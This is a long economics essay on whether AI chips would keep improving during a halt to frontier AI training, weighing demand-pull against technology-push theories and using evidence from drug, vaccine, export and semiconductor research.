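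Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, tested the two views against each other using data at five-year intervals on 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. She linked the industries in two networks, one based on purchases of goods between industries and the other on citations between their patents. She then tested whether growth in an industry's output or patents followed earlier changes among its suppliers, its customers, the industries it cited or the industries that cited it.

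The table gives results from her fullest model. Each number is the percentage change one period after a one percent increase in the item on the left.

| Earlier increase in | Industry's output | Industry's patents |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output | 0.66 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Its customers' output | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Its suppliers' output | 0.09 | −0.01 (not significant) |
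| Patents of industries it cites | 2.64 | 0.26 (weakly significant) |
| Patents of industries that cite it | −0.06 (weakly significant) | −0.04 |

Hötte found no evidence that an industry's patents rose after growth in its own output or its customers' output, as they should have if demand pulled innovation. Patents in the industries that an industry drew on did precede growth in its output and, less certainly, in its patents. The measure behind the figure of 2.64 varied very little between industries, so a one percent change in it was unusual, and the effect is less large than the figure suggests. The results were strongest after 2000.

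Semiconductors look like a good example of technology push in Hötte's data. They ranked first in patents by 1987–1992 but did not enter the top ten in output until 1997–2002. However, Hötte adjusted output for each industry's prices, so when chips get cheaper, the same revenue counts as more output. Part of the apparent market growth after innovation therefore comes from innovation making chips cheaper.

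There are other reasons not to treat the study as a refutation of demand pull. Scherer's patents moved with investment in the same year, and an effect that quick could easily disappear in five-year steps. The model also controls for an industry's past patents, which predict its later ones almost perfectly, so it does not attribute to demand any slow influence already reflected in those past patents. The network omits cloud companies and other buyers outside manufacturing, as well as foreign firms such as TSMC. A standard check on the statistical method fails in all the main regressions, although it can fail for harmless reasons. Hötte also cites an earlier study by Geroski and Walters that found the opposite, with output driving innovation over the business cycle.

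### What each view predicts if chip demand falls suddenly

If orders for AI chips halved within a year and stayed at that level, demand-pull theorists would expect firms to postpone improvements that no longer paid for themselves until demand recovered. Technology-push theorists would expect the underlying inventions to come at about the same time as before, when engineers had solved the technical problems. They could still expect the resulting products to reach the market later, since a foundry has little reason to equip a factory for a new process without customers.

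The predictions about the rate of progress differ most between parts of the supply chain. According to Epoch AI, AI uses about 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of leading-edge logic dies. To illustrate, the table applies Scherer's coefficient of 0.69 for capital goods as if it were a market-size elasticity and compares it with an elasticity of zero, an extreme version of technology push.

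| | High-bandwidth memory | Leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in total orders | 45% | 6% |
| Fall in inventive effort, elasticity 0.69 | 34% | 4% |
| Fall in inventive effort, elasticity 0 | 0% | 0% |

A demand-pull theorist should therefore expect memory research to slow much more than research on new process nodes. If both continued as before, or if the one with the harder technical problems slowed more, technology push would look more plausible. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because Scherer compared industries that had differed in size for years, and a sudden fall may have quite different effects. Publicly funded research, which has contributed to new transistor designs, would not depend directly on chip sales.

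Research might change direction even if the total amount stayed the same. Demand-pull theorists would expect engineers to turn to the needs of the remaining buyers. Rosenberg accepted something similar. Nintil's blog summary of the academic *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* quotes a passage that credits him with the idea that economic needs act as a "focusing device", which draws attention to a problem without guaranteeing a solution.

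On Dosi's theory, engineers would keep making transistors smaller and stacking them more densely, because those are the problems they know how to work on. A slump could matter more if it came when silicon scaling was running out and several technologies were competing to replace it. Markets help choose between paradigms, so losing AI customers at that point could change which technology won.

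## Whether chips would keep improving if frontier AI training stopped

A training halt would change the demand for chips suddenly, so demand-pull and technology-push theorists should expect different things from it. People who worry about hardware overhang rarely put the matter this way. Their argument has three premises:

1. Chips keep improving during the halt.
2. Developers can use the improvement at once when the halt ends.
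3. The resulting jump in AI capabilities is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

Theories of innovation bear on the first premise, the one at issue here. The other two matter because if either were false, better chips would not cause a dangerous jump.

It is unclear whether developers could use the gains at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. Suppose capabilities normally rise by one point a year and developers stop for three years. If they then catch up with an underlying curve, they gain three points almost immediately. If progress resumes at the old rate, they gain one point in the following year and stay three points behind permanently. AI Impacts expects the result to fall between the two, but does not know where. It depends partly on what computing power can do without better methods, for example on how much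 worse than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been in 2018.

Companies could move chips to training fairly quickly if they have kept buying them to run existing models. If better chips are on sale but not yet bought, companies would first have to order them and build data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that uncertain returns will lead investors to expand in steps.

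A jump would be dangerous because researchers would have less time to study each level of capability, and society would have less time to adjust. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this depends on how quickly developers would have gone from today's systems to dangerous ones without a halt. If that would have taken two years, and using up an overhang after a halt also takes two years, researchers have just as long with the systems in between, plus the years of the halt to prepare.

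### The case that computation gets cheaper anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the overhang a serious possibility, but not a certainty. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In one of them, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and AI then advances explosively in a world that has had no chance to learn from weaker systems. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and governments can no longer control them.

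Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is. Another item on the list is that a pause causes a recession and general pessimism about the future. This would make an overhang smaller, because people buy fewer chips in a recession. The length of the pause matters too. Bostrom is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up its lead over competitors. That lead is currently a matter of months, and chips would hardly change in that time.

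Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, has a similar worry about treaties. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that chips and algorithms improve every year, so training that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university laboratory's hardware. Countries could then cheat on an agreement by hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander thinks cheap measures could slow this process, but that stopping it might require measures that seem authoritarian or a slowdown in general economic growth. He treats cheaper computation as part of general technological progress and leaves open how much of it AI companies pay for.

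The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has its own reason to worry about unused computing power. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if such a deal broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants both sides to be able to destroy any data centres built after the deal.

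*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates what could happen if the deal broke down. Under the deal, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion after a breakdown in 2033 would therefore be 25 times faster (5 × 5), and one after a breakdown in 2040 about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

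A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* disputes these speeds because some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips will not produce the result on the first day.

The scenario is also quite different from a plain training halt, because both governments let companies keep building data centres and the economy nearly doubles every year. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with the 2.25-fold that AI 2027 projected. The overhang builds up because people keep paying for more compute, so the warning applies to a training halt only to the extent that AI spending continues. Another commenter on the critique similarly argued that today's language models finance the build-up of compute, so restraining them might slow it.

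The most direct defence of the first premise is that chips have many other buyers. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post pointed out that Nvidia built its business on video games, and that companies would want chips to run existing models even if training stopped. The reader estimated that, after a three-year pause, developers could do the equivalent of 32,000 times as much computation in a training run, multiplying a 64-fold gain from chips, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold increase in spending.

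The estimate for chips is much too high. It assumes that a new generation arrives every year and is four times as good as the last. Epoch AI measured improvement of 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, chips would improve by a factor of only 3.3 in three years, and the total would be about 1,700. Nearly all of that comes from the assumptions about algorithms and spending. A large jump is therefore possible with modest progress in chips, but only if developers are willing to spend far more after the halt than when it began.

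### The case that a halt weakens demand

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (August 2023) disputes the assumption that everything else would carry on as normal while training stopped. It lists what developers need to advance AI, including hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and argues that a halt would reduce demand for nearly all of it. Firms would invest less in chip research and new factories, produce fewer chips and attract fewer people to the field. A sharp jump after the halt would be more plausible if only one input had been held back. With most of them held back, developers would then face several bottlenecks, some of which they might have to clear one after another.

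The post gives little evidence for the size of the effect. It relies partly on the shortage of AI chips at the time. Some readers took the shortage as a sign that manufacturers were expanding cautiously even in a boom, and would cut research and new capacity further if their largest customers left. Others attributed it to the time it takes to build factories and to Nvidia's incentive, as a near-monopolist, to restrict supply. Neither interpretation shows how firms would change their research budgets in a slump. A shortage could also protect chip sales for a while, because the first cancelled orders would shorten the queue of buyers without leaving any factory idle.

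Another reader thought the claims about research and recruitment were extreme. In their view, existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years, and people would avoid the field only if they expected the halt to last more than about five years. If this is right, the first premise is fairly likely to hold for a short halt but much less likely to hold for a long one.

How long people expect a halt to last may matter as much as its actual length. In 2023 Heninger of AI Impacts argued that governments seldom lift bans completely or on schedule. For example, biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban a year later with strict guidelines. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors who expected an AI halt to go the same way would cut spending more than a short interruption would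 justify. Heninger thought capital might return quickly after a halt, but talented people who had moved to other fields would take longer to win back.

Some people would rather restrict chip production directly than rely on falling demand. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that the industry would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train cutting-edge AI again. Forethought's critique leans towards a milder version, in which governments ban new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. Either policy would, by law, make the first premise false or nearly false. How much either would add to a training halt depends on how much chip progress would have slowed without it.

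### Heninger's search for past overhangs

If interrupting a technology normally produces an overhang, there should be historical examples. Heninger looked for them in a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and production over time, and in 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. Where he found something similar, he checked whether an outside event such as a war or a ban had caused the pause.

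The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and significant gains did not resume until 1963, when a jet-propelled car first broke the record. The record then rose very fast for two years and came close to its old trend before pausing again. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the first pause, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958.

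Progress in two other technologies slowed and then sped up, but not because anyone had banned or interrupted them. The capacity of optical cables levelled off and then caught up with its trend because one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while most had needed only one. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

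Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933. He could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that the cost had suddenly fallen. Nuclear power seems similar. Its advocates think looser regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If the trend of the 1960s had continued in the background, they should expect reactors to become about a million times cheaper.

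He concluded that overhangs are uncommon, and that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. But most of these technologies had no separate input that kept improving on its own. Optical cables and accelerators advanced through changes in their own design, and reactors get cheaper largely when companies build them. The absence of an overhang in such cases is weak evidence about AI, which runs on chips that other industries also buy.

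Land speed racing could use jet engines developed for other buyers, and something like an overhang followed. Racing teams bought almost no jet engines, so their absence made no difference to engine research. Heninger himself noted that AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. His best case therefore supports only the claim that an overhang can build up when someone else pays for the input.

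A reader suggested warships as another example. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships between the wars while aircraft kept improving. The United States then started the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more during it. Heninger found the available data on fleet sizes too unreliable to use. The war would also have led to a huge building programme without any treaty, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the treaty.

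### From AI spending to chip prices

People who accept the first premise and people who reject it mostly disagree about how strongly each step in a chain of causes affects the next. AI companies' spending affects chip sales, sales affect research budgets, and research budgets affect technical progress. Progress then affects production costs, which affect prices.

| Link | Why the response might be weak | Why it might be strong |
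|---|---|---|
| AI spending to chip sales | Other industries keep buying | AI uses nearly all of some components |
| Chip sales to research budgets | Firms protect projects already under way | Sales pay for most research |
| Research budgets to technical progress | The next step needs a discovery or slow testing | More engineers solve known problems sooner |
| Technical progress to production cost | Shortages of memory or packaging raise costs | Better processes and designs get more computation from each chip |
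| Production cost to price | Sellers keep the savings as profit | Competitors force them to pass the savings on |

The reader who stressed video games argued that the first link is weak. The LessWrong post assumes that the first two are strong. Some of its critics expected a shortage of expertise to limit hardware progress more than demand does. That would make the third link the weak one, which is close to the technology-push view.

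Each link has a response, r, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in the quantity before it. The total effect is roughly the product of all five:

total response ≈ r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

Suppose, for illustration, that the responses are 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 1 and 1. If AI spending falls by 10 percent, chip sales fall by 5 percent, research budgets by 4 percent and the rate of technical progress by 2 percent. Production cost and price then improve 2 percent more slowly, so a chip whose price-performance would have risen by 40 percent a year improves by 39.2 percent instead. The total response is only 0.2, even though each individual response is at least 0.5.

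Because the responses at each link are multiplied together, a response close to zero at any one link is enough to keep chips improving at nearly the same rate. This favours those who accept the first premise, since their opponents have to show at least a moderate response at every link. But the opponents do not have to show that progress would stop, because any slowdown makes the overhang smaller.

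The product is only approximate because spending also affects price and cost without any change in research. Scarcity raises prices, and factories lower their costs as they gain practice. Cheaper chips also create feedback by encouraging AI companies to buy more.

Chip orders can fall within months of a halt, but projects already under way would keep delivering better chips. If the halt lasted two years, the effects of cancelled research would appear mainly after training resumed. A short halt could therefore leave the overhang almost intact and slow chip progress afterwards.

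The effect of a halt through this chain depends on how much it reduces AI spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, puts spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, and worldwide investment in data centres at almost $1 trillion. Only part of this money goes to chips, since it also pays for buildings and power equipment.

A halt limited to training would not directly affect spending on running existing models. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, expected demand for running models to grow well beyond demand for training. They added that running models often doesn't require the latest hardware, so companies can use a larger number of older chips instead. If so, a halt might reduce total chip sales less than it reduces sales of the newest generation, which do the most to reward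 research.

Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year on chips, $40 billion to train frontier models and $60 billion to run them. If investors abandoned AI, nearly all of that spending could disappear. A halt to frontier training would directly remove at most $40 billion, and less if companies used some of that money to serve more customers. It could also indirectly reduce the other $60 billion, because companies may be buying some of those chips to prepare for better models that the halt would prevent.

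Investors' reactions could widen the loss. One commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that announcing its plan would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one that would follow an announcement that the whole chip supply chain would be destroyed, since nobody could be sure that the temporary pause would end. Another replied that investors would also see a good chance of training resuming soon. Chip firms deciding whether to start a five-year research project would also have to guess how likely training was to resume.

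## Whether a larger market causes more innovation

Demand-pull and technology-push theorists disagree mainly about two links in the chain from AI spending to chip prices: from sales to research, and from research to better technology. Schmookler and Scherer found more inventions where buyers invested more, but the causation could also run the other way, because good inventions attract buyers. To measure the effect of market size on invention, economists look for cases where a market grew or shrank for reasons other than new inventions. They have found most of these cases in medicine, where populations age and governments change insurance rules for reasons mostly unrelated to recent research.

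### New drugs in an ageing population

Between 1970 and 2000, the American baby boom generation moved from youth into middle age, so the market for drugs that young people take shrank while the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. Acemoglu and Linn estimated how the use of 33 categories of drugs varied with age, then calculated how much each market would have changed if only the population's ages and incomes had changed. They compared this "potential market" with the number of new drugs that the American regulator approved. New drugs did not cause the baby boom, so a link between potential market size and drug approvals is good evidence that larger markets bring more new drugs.

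In their 2003 working paper, Acemoglu and Linn found that a potential market one percent larger led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs. In a January 2004 draft, the increase was 7 to 10 percent for all drugs and 5 percent without generic copies. In the version published in 2004, it was 6 percent for all drugs, about 4 percent without generics, and 4 to 6 percent for drugs whose active ingredient was new to the United States. The effect is large in all three versions, but its size depends on details of the method.

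Taken literally, these numbers mean that a market 10 percent larger gets at least 40 percent more drugs. Much of this effect comes from measuring the potential market rather than actual sales. In other data, Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market grew by 1 percent, actual sales grew by about 4 percent. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* that dividing by four lowers the estimate for new active ingredients to between 1 and 1.5. Innovation would then grow roughly in proportion to actual sales.

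In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries and counted new active ingredients launched in any of them. To isolate changes in demand that drug companies had not caused, they used population, national income and deaths from the diseases that each class of drugs treats. Their headline elasticity is 0.23, meaning that a market 10 percent larger gets 2.3 percent more new drugs. This is an average over classes of drugs that respond differently. When they assumed the same elasticity for every class, their preferred method gave only about 0.10.

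With an elasticity of 0.23, one extra drug requires additional revenue of about 4.3 times what an average drug earns (1 divided by 0.23). Dubois and colleagues put this additional revenue at $2.5 billion over the drug's life. They compared it with accounting estimates, in which developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion, including failures, and making, distributing and marketing it took about half of revenue. On those figures, a drug needed $1.6 billion to $2 billion in sales to cover its costs, a little less than their estimate.

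They also offered a simple model of why the response is less than proportional. A market has m potential customers, who differ in which drug suits them best, and t measures how much this matters to them. Each drug costs K to develop, and firms enter until the last one only breaks even. The number of drugs is then

N = √(mt / 2K)

In this model, if the number of potential customers quadruples, the number of drugs (N) only doubles, because competition lowers prices. Revenue, which equals N times the cost of each drug (K), also doubles. The elasticity is therefore 0.5 when economists measure the market in customers and 1 when they measure it in revenue. Dubois and colleagues measured it in revenue and got far less than 1, which in this model must mean that K rises as the market grows. Firms may spend more on each drug to make it better, or the easy discoveries may run out, but it isn't possible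 to tell which from their data.

The gap between the two studies' estimates narrows when both are converted to actual American sales. Filson and colleagues restate the 0.23 as between 0.23 and 0.58, because profit margins are higher in the United States and a dollar of sales there probably pays for more research. The upper figure assumes that sales outside the United States, about 60 percent of the total, have no effect. The remaining difference may come from the data. Dubois and colleagues had sales data only for 1997 to 2007 and estimated earlier sales, which could bias their result towards zero. Acemoglu and Linn left out biologic drugs, which became more important over their period.

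Filson and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue is between 0.25 and 1.5. The range is wide but excludes zero, so it is inconsistent with the extreme technology-push view that market size makes no difference.

### When demand changes suddenly

Because a training halt would be sudden, while ageing is slow and easy to predict, changes in health policy are a better guide to how firms react to surprises. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu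 vaccination.

Finkelstein compared these vaccines with vaccines against diseases that the policies did not affect. New clinical trials rose 2.5-fold, with a delay of about a year, and each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about 6 cents of additional investment. But she found no increase in patents or in preclinical trials, the animal tests that precede clinical trials. An earlier version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, interprets the result as firms bringing existing technology to market rather than developing fundamentally new technology. The evidence for the early stages is weaker, however, because records of preclinical trials are poor and researchers patent relatively little of their basic vaccine research.

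In 2003 the United States passed Medicare Part D, which subsidised prescription drugs for older people from 2006. In a study reviewed by Filson and colleagues, Blume-Kohout and Sood compared drugs that older people use heavily with drugs they rarely use. The number of drugs entering human trials was 26 percent above its earlier trend by 2004–2005, before the subsidies began, and 51 percent above it by 2008–2010. They estimated an elasticity of 2.4 to 4.7 for these trials.

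Filson and colleagues expect the long-run response to be smaller. When a market grows, firms rush to start research, then realise that their rivals have done the same, which will leave less profit for each. In one simulation they describe, every country abandons price controls on drugs, and the number of research programmes almost triples before settling at about 50 percent above its old level. If the same happens in reverse, firms would cut research most sharply just after a fall in demand, then restore some of it as weaker competition made new products more profitable.

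China's government negotiates large price cuts on new drugs but extends insurance to cover them. In *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy didn't cover, and estimated that the policy led to 0.56 more trials per disease per year. Firms apparently cared more about the additional patients than about the lower price. The result is a number of trials rather than an elasticity, so it doesn't narrow the range.

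COVID-19 research grew far more than the size of its market would suggest. *What Drives Innovation* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) compares diseases and finds that the elasticity of research effort with respect to market size is about one half, so a disease with a market ten times as large would get about three times as much research. COVID-19 got 4 to 26 times as much as this rule implies. The rule is not strong causal evidence, because some diseases are easier to study than others. An article from the Economics Observatory suggests several reasons for the extra COVID-19 research, including a supply of untried ideas, no existing drugs to compete with, and researchers' altruism or hope of a good reputation.

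The number of clinical trials worldwide rose by 38 percent in 2020, while trials for diseases other than COVID-19 fell by less than 2 percent. An industry can therefore expand its research quickly without cutting its other research much, at least when the main task is testing.

### Exporters, energy prices and wind turbines

The best evidence from manufacturing comes from France. If a French firm sells pumps to Brazil and Brazil starts importing more pumps from everyone, the firm's market grows through no effort of its own. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, calculated such changes for French manufacturers between 1995 and 2012. When export demand rose by one percent, French manufacturers as a whole applied for 62 more patents on new inventions, an elasticity of 0.81.

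Sales and employment rose immediately, but the patents came two to five years later. Only firms with above-average productivity patented more, even though sales rose just as much at the other firms. Aghion and colleagues think that a growing market also attracts competitors, who take customers mainly from the weaker firms, giving those firms less reason to innovate.

Hötte, by contrast, found no sign that an industry's patents followed growth in demand. A lag of two to five years should have shown up in her five-year data, so timing alone probably doesn't explain why her results differ from those of Aghion and colleagues. They compared firms within an industry, while she compared industries. If growing firms hire engineers away from their rivals, the growing firms' patents increase while the industry's total stays the same.

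Energy prices can show whether demand also changes the direction of research. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found more energy-saving inventions when energy was expensive. Popp also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors in each field. Both energy prices and existing knowledge strongly affected innovation, and leaving out knowledge distorted the results. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) describes a study that found that 10 percent higher fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10 percent and reduced innovation in dirty technologies.

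Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied products directly rather than patents, which measure innovation only indirectly. From 1960 to 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears, an American retailer, became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, efficiency improved a great deal and cost barely changed. Engineers had apparently shifted from reducing cost to improving efficiency. Acemoglu and Linn caution that neither this study nor Popp's proves that energy prices were the cause.

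Californian wind power is a counterexample, at least for important inventions. State and federal incentives created a multibillion-dollar market there in the 1980s. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) found that applications for highly cited patents fell steeply just as demand began to grow rapidly. One reason was that the industry had settled on a turbine with three blades facing the wind, which left little room for other designs. Investors also doubted that the incentives would last long enough to reward slow research, and public research funding was declining.

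The cost of Californian wind power still fell about tenfold, through larger turbines and gradual changes to blades, transmissions and controls. Operators also learned where to place turbines and how to run them. Nemet's findings therefore count against the idea that demand brings forward radical inventions, but not against the idea that it makes an existing technology cheaper.

### More products, more research and better technology

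These studies measure three different outcomes: the number of products on sale, such as drugs or chip models; research spending, which economists often have to approximate by counting trials; and improvement in the technology, such as a drug that cures more patients or a chip that does more computation per dollar. Only the third matters directly for hardware overhang.

| Study | Change in demand | What it counted | Elasticity |
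|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing and incomes in the US | Products: new active ingredients | 4–6 (potential market), 1–1.5 (actual sales) |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income in 14 countries | Products: new active ingredients | 0.23 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare Part D | Research: early human trials | 2.4–4.7 |
| Agarwal and Gaule | Differences between diseases | Research: effort per disease | About 0.5 |
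| Aghion and colleagues | Export demand | New inventions: patents | 0.81 |

No row measures how much better the technology became. Patents come closest, but they cover trivial inventions as well as important ones.

The number of products can respond strongly to market size even when technology responds weakly. For example, a larger market attracts more generic copies of existing drugs. Acemoglu and Linn also note that the extra drugs a larger market brings may be less effective than the others. Finkelstein estimated that, for most of the diseases she studied, the additional vaccines only took sales from existing ones. Similarly, a chip designer might respond to a larger market by selling one design in six versions with different amounts of memory.

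The response of innovation to a larger market can shrink at each stage. Suppose a chip industry's market and research spending both double. Engineers are scarce, so their average cost rises from $200,000 to $250,000 a year, and research effort (spending divided by the cost of an engineer) rises by only 60 percent. Engineers also duplicate some of each other's work, so assume that the yearly improvement grows with the square root of research effort.

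| | Before | After the market doubles | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip models launched per year | 10 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Research spending | $10 billion | $20 billion | 1.0 |
| Engineers | 50,000 | 80,000 | 0.7 |
| Yearly improvement in speed | 40% | 51% | 0.3 |

The elasticities use logarithms because the changes are large. Counting chip models would give a response four times as strong as that of the technology.

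Product counts can also understate the effect of demand. In the model by Dubois and colleagues, firms in a larger market may spend more on improving each drug, which holds down the number of drugs. Chip firms may do the same, since a designer that expects to sell twice as many accelerators can put twice the budget into one flagship model.

### Applying the estimates to chips

If orders for AI chips halved, total orders would fall by about 45 percent for high-bandwidth memory and 6 percent for leading-edge logic. If research responded to market size as it does for drugs, with an elasticity between 0.25 and 1.5, it would fall by 14 to 59 percent in memory and 1.5 to 9 percent in logic. The fall in logic would be modest even at the highest elasticity because phones and laptops also use chips made on new process nodes. An arthritis drug, by contrast, has no large group of buyers other than arthritis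 patients.

Sharing a technology between markets also makes the drug estimates harder to interpret. The studies mostly compare one category with another, so a move of researchers between categories can look like an increase in research. For example, suppose two drug categories have 100 researchers each, the market for the first grows by 10 percent, and 10 researchers move from the second category to the first. The first now has 22 percent more researchers than the second (110 against 90), which looks like an elasticity of about 2, even though total research has not changed.

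Engineers who moved from AI accelerators to phone processors might still help improve manufacturing processes and packaging that accelerators could use after a halt. Chip technology in general should therefore respond less to AI spending than AI-specific designs do.

The semiconductor industry also has fewer firms than the drug industry. Economists who model the drug industry assume that a larger market attracts new firms, but a rival would need many years to build an EUV machine, however large the market became. A dominant firm may also gain less from an improvement that replaces its own product. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the leading firm does no research for this reason. Nvidia and ASML do research anyway, partly because customers who already own a chip or a machine will buy another only if it is better. Still, if fewer firms enter and leave the market, research should respond less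 to demand.

However, firms with few rivals duplicate less of each other's research, so each project they cancel slows progress more. The French evidence also suggests that the leading chip firms would respond strongly to a larger market, if they resemble the more productive exporters. The small number of chip firms probably makes research spending less responsive to market size than it is in drugs, but makes progress depend more on that spending.

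Long lead times matter because firms have to guess what demand will be when a project ends. Drug research takes longer than most chip projects, at 10 to 15 years from research to approval, but drug companies can forecast the number of 60-year-olds decades ahead. Nobody can forecast AI spending that well. A foundry planning a process for the 2030s should therefore respond less to one year's sales than drug companies respond to an ageing population.

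Firms' research depends on current sales as well as expectations. Raising money from investors usually costs more than using profits, so a fall in sales can reduce research even if the long-run outlook is unchanged. A halt in sales therefore affects research more at a firm with little cash than at one with plenty.

The effect also depends on how far prices fall. Filson and colleagues describe a simulation by Abbott and Vernon of price cuts in the American drug market. The elasticity of new human trials with respect to revenue was about 0.6 for cuts of 10 to 25 percent and about 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent. It was higher for the larger cuts because profits shrink faster than revenue when prices fall, and more projects stop being worthwhile.

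How much a slump in chip demand threatens research depends partly on the supplier's profit margin. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so if Nvidia cut the price from $35,000 to $28,000, its profit per chip before research and other overheads would fall by 24 percent. For a hypothetical memory maker whose product costs $70 to make and sells for $100, the same 20 percent cut would reduce profit per unit by two-thirds, from $30 to $10. A slump that lowers prices would therefore threaten research more at low-margin suppliers than at Nvidia. If prices stayed the same and only unit sales fell, profit before overheads would fall in proportion to sales at both firms.

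Finally, chip improvements build on each other more than drugs for different diseases do. If a halt slowed improvement from 40 to 35 percent a year for three years, chips would end up 2.46 times as good as at the start instead of 2.74 times. Even if improvement then returned to 40 percent a year, chips would remain 10 percent behind the old path. Popp's results suggest that the loss could grow, since inventors are more productive when they have better knowledge to build on.

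But a slump may also leave easier problems unsolved. Engineers who returned afterward could start with those, and might make up some of the missed progress faster than they would have made it without the slump. How much they could make up depends on how quickly chip improvements get harder to find.

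## How much research each improvement in chips takes

The best evidence on how quickly chip improvements get harder to find comes from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades. Moore's law is a record of what engineers achieved rather than a law of nature, and it concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, not the chip's speed or cost.

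*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth in chip density with the research behind it. Density that doubles every two years grows by about 35 percent a year when compounded continuously, or 41 percent from one year to the next. To sustain that growth, the industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of about 6.8 percent a year.

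"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 percent every year, rather than measuring each year's growth, so its estimate of the fall in research productivity depends entirely on how much research effort rose. If Moore's law slowed towards the end of the period, research productivity fell further than the paper estimates.

### Counting the researchers

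The team collected the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world for the working-paper version (2017), including Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research in many other fields, so the team counted their spending in proportion to the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors.

The headline figure appears to rest on this broad count. A narrow count scales every firm's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. This makes a big difference for Intel, whose share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Some variants also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that specialise in memory or in chips for cars and televisions.

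| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The figure for Intel alone is misleading. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the increase in research reflects that one firm's growth. But research productivity also fell a lot in all the other versions of the calculation.

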